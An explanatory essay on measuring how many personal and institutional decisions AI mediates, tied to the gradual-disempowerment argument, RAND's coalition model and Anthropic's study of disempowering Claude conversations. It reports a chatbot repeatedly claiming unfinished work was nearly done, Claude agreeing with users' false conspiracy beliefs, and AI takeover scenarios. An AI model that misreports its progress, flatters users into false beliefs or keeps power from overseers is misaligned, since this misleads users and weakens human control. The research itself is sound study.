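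Netflix's figures suggest that such systems have a large role. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80% of the 97 billion hours viewed in the first half of 2026 to Netflix's recommender, but the 80% comes from a paper published in 2015. Aridor and colleagues define recommendations as titles on the home page, so a viewer who opened Netflix to watch a particular film and found it there would count as having followed one.

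The main argument against counting every pick from a feed as mediated by AI is that people might have chosen much of the same content anyway. Guo and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, warn that views and clicks combine the effects of a film's quality, the algorithm's behaviour, the way the screen presents the film and the size of its audience. They propose estimating what people would have watched without a particular film or a particular decision by the algorithm.

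Aridor and colleagues use a simple model that shows when a recommendation makes a difference. A viewer's inclination to choose film j is

V = U + b if the system recommends it, and V = U if it doesn't,

where U is how much she would value the film and b is a bonus for being recommended, mainly because the film is easier to find. She picks the film with the highest V, or nothing if every V is below zero. Say Ruth values a thriller at 5 and a comedy at 6, and b is 2. If the system recommends the thriller, it scores 7 and she watches it instead of the comedy. If she had valued the thriller at 8, she would have chosen it with or without the recommendation. Her viewing history would look the same in both cases.

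*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a more elaborate model to the viewing of two million American users to estimate how often recommendations matter. It estimates that engagement would fall by 16% with random recommendations, 12% with recommendations based on popularity, and 4% with an algorithm of the kind Netflix used a decade earlier. These figures are far below 80%, but they measure only the drop in engagement. People could watch almost as much as before and still watch entirely different films, and even the random system would still put titles in front of them.

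Another of their results comes closer to what the decision share requires. They compared the chance that a person watches a title recommended to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because the system recommends titles to people already more likely to watch them. The other 49% came from the recommendation itself, mostly because it had more effect on the people targeted than it would have had on an average user.

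If Ruth's four picks followed that pattern, the feed would have changed about two of them, and her share would be 6 of 20, or 30%. This is only a rough guide, because Netflix subscribers can search or browse, while a short-video feed usually offers one video at a time and could well have a larger effect. Netflix employees also wrote or co-wrote all three papers, and the company benefits if its recommender appears effective. However, Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against a randomised experiment, and its predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results.

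Asking what Ruth would have watched anyway has its own weakness, because a recommender may have shaped her tastes. Villiger describes how a system can make its predictions more accurate by changing what people like. If it keeps suggesting one kind of film, people may come to enjoy it. Ruth might then choose such a film without a recommendation, and the estimate would wrongly attribute the choice to her own preferences.

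Including feeds also makes a trend harder to interpret. Aridor and colleagues report an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept an old version of the recommender while others received each improvement. The improvements increased both total viewing and the share of plays that came from recommendations. A decision share that includes feeds can therefore rise because the algorithms have improved, even if people are no more willing to let AI choose for them.

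Choices made in feeds could also far outnumber all others. If Ruth's 90 minutes of video consisted of 30-second clips and each clip she watched or skipped counted as a choice, the feed would contribute 180 choices instead of 4. Her decision share would be 184 of 196, or 94%, and would hardly change if she stopped using chatbots and agents altogether. Feeds clearly mediate choices, but they are best reported as a separate share, beside the one for advice and delegation.

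### Should search summaries count?

An AI summary at the top of search results informs a choice by answering a question directly. If Ruth searches for a pharmacy's opening hours, reads in the summary that it closes at eight, and sets off, she has relied on AI as much as if she had asked a chatbot. The fact that she didn't ask for a summary seems irrelevant to whether it influenced her.

Algorithms also rank the links below the summary. If we count the summary but not the ranking, mediation depends on whether AI wrote the words on the screen. Counting both would make almost every choice that follows a web search AI-mediated, even when Ruth went straight to a site she already knew. Counting every search that displays a summary would also be too broad, because the user may not read it.

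A workable rule would count a summary if the person read it and her choice depended on something in it. Ruth spent ten minutes reading summaries that day, yet she listed 12 choices as free of AI. If the summaries informed two of those choices, her share of AI-mediated choices would rise from 20% to 30% if feeds aren't counted, or from 40% to 50% if they are.

A search company could measure how strongly summaries influence people's choices by hiding them from a random half of the people searching for, say, fridges, and comparing which models the two groups went on to buy. Counting clicks wouldn't be enough, because a summary may persuade someone who never clicks on anything to buy a particular fridge from a local shop.

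### Weighting by stakes, money or reversibility

In all of these counts, a video matters as much as a lease. Researchers can instead give each choice a weight, w, and calculate

weighted decision share = Σ(w × a) ÷ Σw,

where a is 1 for mediated choices and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the two pieces of advice Ruth followed were about a $600 fridge and a $15 supper. The advice she rejected was against renewing her lease, which costs $12,000 for the year. The trip cost $1,200, the videos cost nothing extra, and her other 12 choices cost $185 in total. She also rates, from 1 to 10, how much each choice would matter if it turned out to be wrong. The lease gets 10, the trip 6, the fridge 5, and the supper and each video 1. The other 12 add up to 24, so the total is 50. Three of the 20 choices would be hard to undo: the lease, the trip and an angry email to her sister, which she wrote without AI.

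| Weight | AI settled it | Consulted or delegated | Feeds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices equal | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Stakes, as Ruth rates them | 24% | 44% | 52% |
| Money | 13% | 99% | 99% |
| Only choices that are hard to undo | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Spending is easy to verify from receipts, but one large purchase can dominate the result. Without the lease, AI would have settled 91% of Ruth's spending that day instead of 13%. The price may also exaggerate what was at stake. If another flat would have cost her $11,400, the financial difference between the options was $600. When decisions are weighted by money, the angry email gets no weight because it cost nothing to send.

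Reversibility matters because a person can correct a bad recommendation only if she can still change her mind. It is a poor weight on its own, though, because even minor choices, such as what to eat for supper or which video to watch, can't be undone afterward. Researchers would have to measure how much money, time or trouble it would take to correct a mistake. For a flight booking, that amount can change within a day if the airline allows free cancellation for the first 24 hours.

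People can rate the stakes of decisions about health, friendships and money on one scale, but they may use the scale differently, and someone who has just taken a chatbot's advice might play down how much the choice mattered. Other people's ratings could serve as a check. Camilleri (2023), in *An investigation of big life decisions*, asked 62 people what makes a decision big and derived ten elements, such as being costly, long-lasting, hard to undo and likely to affect several people. Another 120 people rated how far each element applied to dozens of types of decision, and how big each decision was. Marrying, having a child and buying a home stood out as both important and common. Researchers could build a similar scale for smaller choices and give each choice the average rating for its type.

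Stakes seem the best basis for a single weighted figure because they can reflect both cost and reversibility. The unweighted share should still appear beside it, since the weights depend on judgments that some readers will reject.

### Fewer minutes, more decisions

It might seem that people who leave more of their decisions to AI would also spend more time with it. But the time they spend is

number of mediated choices × average minutes per choice,

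and delegation can reduce the second number faster than it increases the first, because the person no longer has to read about the options.

On the original day, Ruth spent her 24 minutes with the chatbot discussing three choices. A year later, she might stop consulting the chatbot and hand nine of her 20 choices to the agent, with a one-minute instruction for each. Her time with AI systems would fall to nine minutes, and her attention share on the narrow count would fall from 2.5% to 0.9%. The share of her choices that AI settled would triple, from 15% to 45%.

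The wide attention share would stay at 12.9% if Ruth used the 15 minutes she had saved to watch her video feed. Time with AI can also increase without affecting many decisions, as when someone chats with an invented character for an hour every evening.

Standing instructions widen the divergence. Camilleri cites Weiss and colleagues, who define a big decision as one that creates a personal policy and so simplifies many small decisions later. Telling an agent to reorder the groceries every week creates such a policy. Ruth makes one choice in the first week, and after that the agent chooses the brands and quantities without taking any of her time.

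Ruth may then stop noticing that there is anything to decide. Suppose six of the nine delegated choices become standing instructions and she no longer lists them. Her list then has 14 choices, three of them delegated, so her measured share is 21%, less than half of the true 45%. Researchers could recover the missing six from the agent's log, provided they grouped its steps into choices about as large as those on her list.

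## The case for treating AI mediation as a sign of gradual disempowerment

Ruth loses little if she forgets that an agent orders her groceries, because she can cancel the instruction at any time. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when companies, media and governments leave choices to AI in the same way. They argue that these institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, attention and consent. As institutions come to rely on AI instead, they would have less reason to give people what they want. If this argument is right, a rising share of AI-mediated choices could be an early sign that people are losing influence.

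### Why institutions have needed people

In this account, people steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer institutions without trying, because institutions can't run without people. For example, cafés sell coffee because millions of people spend some of their wages on it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, workers' share of GDP had stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, people would earn a smaller share of the income and have less say in what the economy produces.

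States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and so can be less attentive to their citizens. The comparison with states that come to rely on AI is suggestive, but Norway has remained democratic with a great deal of oil money. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which may make it the more relevant case for countries that are democracies now.

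An idea spreads only if people notice and adopt it, and an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what circulates. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for gradual disempowerment, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only one work for this, from 2014, which is thin support for such a large claim.

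None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Competition may be enough, since a company that checks every AI decision will be slower than one that doesn't. People also can't rely on one institution to correct another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. They might be richer than before, which is why Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

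### From accepted advice to lost influence

At a hypothetical supermarket chain, buyers decide which products to stock. At first they ask an AI system for recommendations and overrule it when they disagree. The recommendations are usually good, and a rival that lets its system place orders directly restocks faster, so the chain makes its buyers' approval a formality. It stops training buyers because it expects the job to disappear. After some years, nobody there can do the work without the system, and a buyers' strike would no longer empty the shelves. If the same thing happened in most occupations, governments would collect less tax from wages and lose one of their reasons to listen to workers.

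In gradual disempowerment, the share of choices that AI mediates rises first, and people lose influence later, when it may be too late to correct. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, gives three reasons why it may be too late in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over from them, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

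Two mathematical models support his point about skills. In the first, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), good AI advice weakens people's incentive to learn, and their learning also sustains the community's shared general knowledge. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate agentic AI does more harm than good, and shared knowledge can pass a tipping point. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability and delegation together and also finds a critical threshold. These models show that a gradual rise in delegation could cause an abrupt loss. How close any real society is to such a point depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly people forget unused skills.

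### Which indicators have data

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. Data exist for several of them, though most were collected for other purposes.

| System | Indicator | Data today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers' share of GDP | Yes, in official statistics |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official series |
| Economy | Major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | Only surveys on related questions |
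| Economy | Unsupervised spending by AI | Surveys of users, but no totals in money |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Industry accounts, but no agreed list of AI-heavy industries |
| Culture | Widely consumed content made by people or by AI | No regular series |
| Culture | How common and how deep human–AI relationships are | Some surveys and donated chats |
| Culture | Changes in how culture spreads | Early, indirect evidence |
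| Culture | AI's ability to persuade and move people | Separate experiments, no standard series |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Public texts that anyone could analyse |
| State | AI's role in law, policy and security | Very little |
| State | How well democratic mechanisms work | Expert ratings of democracy, not specific to AI |

A "yes" in the table doesn't make an indicator useful. Laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI, and ratings of democracy can fall because of a coup. For culture, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno found evidence that generative AI already influences how people express themselves, but no measure of how much of culture it affects.

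Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how changes in one system affect another, for example by measuring how much AI is involved in lobbying and financial regulation. That would require data on both systems over the same period.

### Corporate decisions

The fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI is the institutional counterpart of Ruth's decision share. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) comes close to measuring it with a survey question about the fraction of a firm's recurring operational and strategic decisions that AI recommends or makes. The five answers range from none to more than 55%, but each also specifies how much authority AI has. For example, "10–30%" also means that a person must approve the recommendations, while "more than 55%" means full automation with human review of exceptions, so no answer fits a firm in which AI recommends 80% of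 decisions and people approve every one.

The best official data come from British finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The firms also rated 62% of uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. These ratings are valuable because a measure of major decisions needs some way to rate importance.

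The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the next survey in the series. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of firms had deployed AI agents by then, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to decide trades on its own. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that most firms now use AI in some form, so using adoption as a proxy for authority would greatly overstate AI's authority here.

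The earlier 2% is a share of uses and the later 2% is a share of firms, so the two figures don't establish a flat trend. Suppose 100 firms each have ten uses of AI, and 20 of the 1,000 uses, or 2%, are fully autonomous. The share of firms with a fully autonomous use could then be anywhere from 2%, if two firms have all 20, to 20%, if each belongs to a different firm. The later figure is also imprecise. About 100 firms completed the survey, so 2% is roughly two firms, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

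A July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders had similar results outside British finance. Fortune (2025) reports that 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run core processes, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell products in this market, sponsored the research. The figures also measure trust, and a firm under competitive pressure may hand decisions to agents before it trusts them.

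### Spending without supervision

The consultancy EY surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets, and 16% said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention (Metro Atlanta CEO, *EY Survey*, 2026). Ten percent had used an agent to buy products, and 11% had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. In Epoch AI's March poll, about 5% of American adults had ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously. The difference is probably due in part to EY's wider range of examples, which included driverless taxis and automatic refills of a shopping cart.

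Chat records suggest that people still rarely let AI spend their money. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini interactions from 6,304 people in the United States and India. People mostly wanted information or help with a financial judgement, and seldom asked AI to carry out a transaction. This finding and EY's could both be correct, because one purchase in six months is enough to count in EY's survey but would be a tiny share of a person's chats. An agent inside a shop's own app also wouldn't appear in the chats.

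Neither source shows how much money AI spends unsupervised, which is what Kulveit and colleagues want to know. The amount could be large. If consumer spending is 70% of GDP and AI agents chose a tenth of it, they would direct spending equal to 7% of GDP.

### Billions of recorded decisions

For some institutional decisions, the total is already recorded, so the automated share can be calculated. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report each decision to remove or restrict users' content, with reasons. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts 3.8 billion such decisions by 367 platforms over six months. About 1.6 billion of them (43%) were fully automated, with no person taking part.

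This does measure an institution's decision share, but only for one kind of decision. Automated decisions don't always involve AI, since a simple filter can block a banned link. Most of the decisions also matter little to society, and the platforms report them themselves. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) describes earlier research that found inconsistencies in the reports.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) also reports that people got almost 50 million decisions reversed. If platforms had made 3.8 billion decisions in every half-year, the reversals would be about 0.3% of the total. The rate could be this low because most decisions were right, or because few people challenged them. If a government department published the same three numbers (decisions, automated decisions and reversals) for benefits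 or visas, it would fill much of the gap in data on government decisions.

### RAND's model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to measure influence in group decisions, based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective choice. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

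Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions and the composition of minimal coalitions. They identify three routes by which people lose agency:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive groups.
- AI agenda control: AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

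A five-person committee that needs three votes to pass a proposal shows how the metrics work. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, three votes needed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two people removed, two votes needed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two of the five seats given to AI | 10 | 3 | 1 |
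| Three of the five seats given to AI | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| AI picks the proposals, five people vote | 10 | 4 | 0 |

When AI takes two seats, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, but their composition changes. Six of the ten now consist of two people and one AI system, three consist of one person and two AI systems, and one consists of the three remaining people. These people can still pass anything they all agree on, but if one of them dissents, the other two need support from an AI system. If AI takes one more seat, the two people left can no longer pass anything on their own, and they can't block anything the AI systems agree on. A steady change in seats therefore produces an abrupt change in power, which is one reason to follow the figures over time.

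In the last row, all five people keep their votes, but the committee can pass a proposal only if an AI system has put it on the agenda. Every minimal coalition now consists of the AI system and three people. The AI system belongs to all ten of these coalitions, while each person belongs to only six. It can block any proposal, though it can't force one through. If it leaves out a proposal that four members would have preferred, they may never find out. Counting only the votes would miss the AI system's role, since people cast all of them.

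Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Suppose the three AI systems in the fourth row run on the same model and always vote alike. In practice, those three are then the only minimal coalition, and they decide everything. Who is in the coalition still matters, because a human jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury.

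The model requires researchers to know who actually decides. An employee who approves 1,440 agent requests a week would count as a member of every coalition, even if she reads almost none of the requests. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar possible outcome for whole countries, in which elections continue but representatives only ratify what algorithms recommend. Boudreaux therefore suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making.

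The RAND report also recommends that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Organisations would check whether they could still restore human decision-making. The supermarket chain, for example, could ask its buyers to work without the system for a week each year.

### Who gains the power

When people lose influence, other people may gain it. For example, the supplier of the committee's three identical AI systems might be able to change how they vote. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking such shifts by measuring the power that technology companies, governments, universities and civil society have over one another.

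Their approach follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Suppose the company behind Ruth's shopping agent can raise the chance that she buys a certain fridge from 20% to 50% by listing it first. The company's data about her are the basis of its power, the ranking is the means, her purchases are the scope, and the 30-point increase is the degree. Kim and colleagues would also record what the company gives up to influence her and what she would lose by refusing.

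So far the index is a framework without scores. The researchers recommend asking experts from all the groups, over several anonymous rounds, which indicators to use. They also warn against reducing power to a single number. The British surveys already contain one suitable indicator. In 2024 the three most-named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the suppliers firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. Even a bank that doesn't let AI systems trade may depend on a supplier whose faulty update could disrupt many banks at once.

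The index would complement RAND's metrics but couldn't replace them. It measures disparities between four groups of people, and those might not change if all four lost influence to AI systems at the same rate.

### What a warning indicator must do

An indicator must change before the harm occurs. Workers' share of GDP would probably change too late, because it falls only once AI has replaced a good deal of paid work. Wages could even be falsely reassuring, since in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues they rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Decision-making authority should change earlier, because a company has to let AI place orders before it can do without the employees who place them now.

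An early indicator gives little warning if researchers measure it too seldom. If AI made 2% of major decisions in some industry and the share doubled every year, a survey every two years would find 2%, then 8%, then 32%, and the share would reach 64% a year after the last survey.

A measure of disempowerment must also distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't, and Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among the open questions. Measures of control have a similar problem. A manager who overrides 5% of AI recommendations may be catching every bad one, but if 20% are bad, she is missing at least three quarters of them. Her employer could find out by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many she catches. *I started with a workplace question*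 suggests difficulty doing a task without AI as another sign to look for.

Existing data meet the requirement of comparability over time least well. In *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions*, kamanda reports more than 10 billion decisions from 154 platforms in an earlier six-month period, so the EU database has since gained platforms and lost more than half its volume. Such changes alone can move the automated share. If one platform had made six of the 10 billion decisions and automated 90% of them, while the others automated 43%, the overall share would have been 71%. It would drop to 43% if that platform stopped filing reports. The European Commission has also aligned the database's categories with those in platforms' transparency reports, which makes platforms easier to compare now but can break a series that began under the old categories. Publishing the data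 under both sets of categories for a year would show the size of the break.

Researchers normally test a warning indicator against past events. BSE Focus' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a model that uses news coverage to detect disruptions such as coups. Its developers trained it on data from 1989 to 2014, then checked how many later events it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Nobody can do this for gradual disempowerment because there are no completed cases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes longitudinal studies for military AI, where people may cede authority before anyone detects a loss of control, but says the concept first needs a clear formal definition. Researchers could at least test single links in the argument, such as whether firms that automate more decisions later train fewer people to make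 them.

### Separate series for people and institutions

A figure that combined personal and institutional choices would mostly reflect the personal ones, because there are far more of them. Suppose a town of 1,000 people makes 50,000 personal choices a day and its council makes ten decisions. If AI took over all ten, AI's share of all decisions would rise by 0.02 percentage points. Weighting decisions by their stakes would help, but someone would have to judge how much more a planning decision should count than a choice of supper.

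The two shares can also move in opposite directions. People might stop asking chatbots for advice while banks automated every loan decision, or consult AI about everything while banks kept people in charge. A combined figure could stay level in both cases. The two shares also need different remedies. Ruth can go back to doing her own grocery order, but she can't opt out of her bank's lending system, and a course in using chatbots wouldn't change who approves her loan.

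Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends mainly on the institutional series, because it concerns whether companies and states still need people. Personal use matters to the argument where individual choices together put pressure on institutions, as in spending and voting, and where people take their habits to work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams that combine people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If AI distorted the judgement of the people in those teams, and the teams still outcompeted people working alone, economically important work could drift away from human values. Personal delegation would be a useful early signal if it regularly rose a year or two before delegation in the same country's firms, but researchers could discover this pattern only by keeping the two series separate.

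## Whether a rising share shows a loss of human influence

A company's programmers can keep control of its software even if AI writes all the code. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* uses this example to argue that we can learn little about power from adoption figures, and adds that many people would welcome the change because AI would be doing valuable work for them. When AI writes 100% of the code, a programmer may have more influence than before if she decides what the software should do, tests it and finishes twice as much, or less if she accepts code she can't follow.

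People also left decisions to others long before chatbots. Patients take the pills their doctor prescribes, and savers let a fund manager pick their shares. When drivers got satellite navigation, software began to choose many of their routes, but they still decided where to go and presumably got lost less often. A sceptic could say that Ruth, too, chose her own holiday, even though her agent books the flight.

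Deferring to AI can be the best policy. Suppose AI picks the better of two fridges 90% of the time and Ruth 70% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she always ends up with her own pick and is right 70% of the time. She would do better to accept its advice every time, though that would raise AI's share of her decisions. If AI's share is rising because its advice has improved, it seems odd to call that a loss.

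### Daily users who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. Between April and July 2025, the researchers studied 51 daily chatbot users (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin). Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, often looking through their recent chatbot conversations with them. In each country, four participants also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, which could reveal differences between participants' own accounts and what others had seen.

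People most often felt more able to shape their own lives. They described getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and dealing better with others. A smaller number felt more able to handle institutions. One parent in Singapore, for example, now felt able to judge whether clinicians knew enough to help their autistic son.

Even serious mistakes did little to reduce use among people who felt these gains. One business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was almost finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh the benefits against the harm from errors, rather than simply withdrawing their trust after a failure.

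The study can't show how common such gains are, because it recruited only daily users and so missed anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt less capable and given up. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research and employed several of the researchers. A more basic problem is that people can feel capable without being so. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory, or may weaken people's skills later. One participant had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

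The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. One woman, who had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends, relied on a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". Her use could be a sign of new strength or of how little other help she had, and her decision share would be high in both cases.

### Inside 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried to measure harm to people's judgement directly, using conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

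They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might persuade her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might instead leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, even though she values nature more. Or she might understand both the facts and her own values, but ask the system to write her public comment because she is short of time, and submit something that misstates her position.

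A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this with a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about her illness, so the potential is always there, but it causes no harm if the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest. They looked for three kinds of potential:

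- Reality distortion: the AI confirms or supplies beliefs that may be false.
- Value judgement distortion: the person leaves it to the AI to say what is right, or what someone deserves.
- Action distortion: the person leaves it to the AI to decide or write something that ought to express her values.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. When a conversation scored moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs of actual harm, such as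 regret or actions based on a false belief.

These are the rates in the paper and in Anthropic's summary of it:

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

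Severe forms of each kind occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Action distortion, the closest of the three kinds to delegation, is the rarest at the severe level but the most common at the other two levels. It appears in almost 1% of conversations when moderate cases are counted along with severe ones.

The rates are also shares of conversations, not of people. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have a 54% chance of at least one case. Cases are probably much more concentrated among a few people, but the study looked at each conversation separately, so its results don't show whether they are.

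Ratings of something so rare are sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as severe for reality distortion, half of the severe cases would be false. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The study probably missed cases too, because the first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound, and don't present any of their rates as precise.

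### Where it happens, and who asks for it

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations.

This is strong evidence for the sceptics' point about adoption. Suppose the people of a town have 1,000 conversations a week with a chatbot, 50 of them about relationships. At a rate of 8%, four of those 50 have disempowerment potential. If the rate for the other 950 is 1%, they add nine or ten, for a total of 13 or 14. Local programmers then start having another 1,000 conversations a week about code, with a rate of 0.1%. The town's use of AI has doubled, but the number of conversations with disempowerment potential has risen by only one.

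In the worrying conversations, people asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer. Claude rarely pushed them towards something they hadn't asked for. Some sent the message and later told Claude "it wasn't me". Others came to believe that a conspiracy was targeting them, with Claude agreeing at every step. Anthropic describes this as people giving up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

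Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger proportion of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, but above average when they had apparently taken on false beliefs. Approval is therefore poor evidence that a conversation did no harm, since the people most misled may not know it.

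Training models to maximise approval could make disempowering answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the preference model. This is better than raw approval would suggest, but selecting by score also did little to reduce disempowering answers.

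### The rise during 2025

In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. People brought more personal subjects to Claude during that time, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change of topic can't fully explain the increase.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have been abrupt. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or a different set of people may have begun to rate their conversations.

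Better models could by themselves raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential, because people would have fewer plain failures to complain about. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about failures and 30 cases (3%) of disempowerment potential. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 30 cases make up 3.75% of the remaining 800 conversations.

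Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. The rise is weaker evidence than the December rates, which came from a random sample of all consumer conversations. Neither set of figures shows the net effect of talking to Claude, because the researchers didn't count the conversations that left people better informed or surer of what they wanted.

### Why deference and lost skill don't count by themselves

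The paper doesn't treat all dependence on AI as a loss, even though two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Children defer to their parents, and some adults freely choose to put themselves under another person's authority. In this account, deference is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values.

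Losing a skill is likewise disempowering only when a person needs it to see the world accurately, to know what matters to her or to act on it. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she likes. The ability to write an apology in her own words, however, might well be such a skill.

By this standard, Ruth could leave half of her choices to an agent without being disempowered, while a single conversation could disempower her if it turned her against her sister on false grounds. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to know what is true and what Ruth values. It also considers only one situation at a time. If Ruth lost the ability to navigate without GPS, the definition would not count this as disempowerment until GPS failed and she needed the skill.

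### Whether people check what they accept

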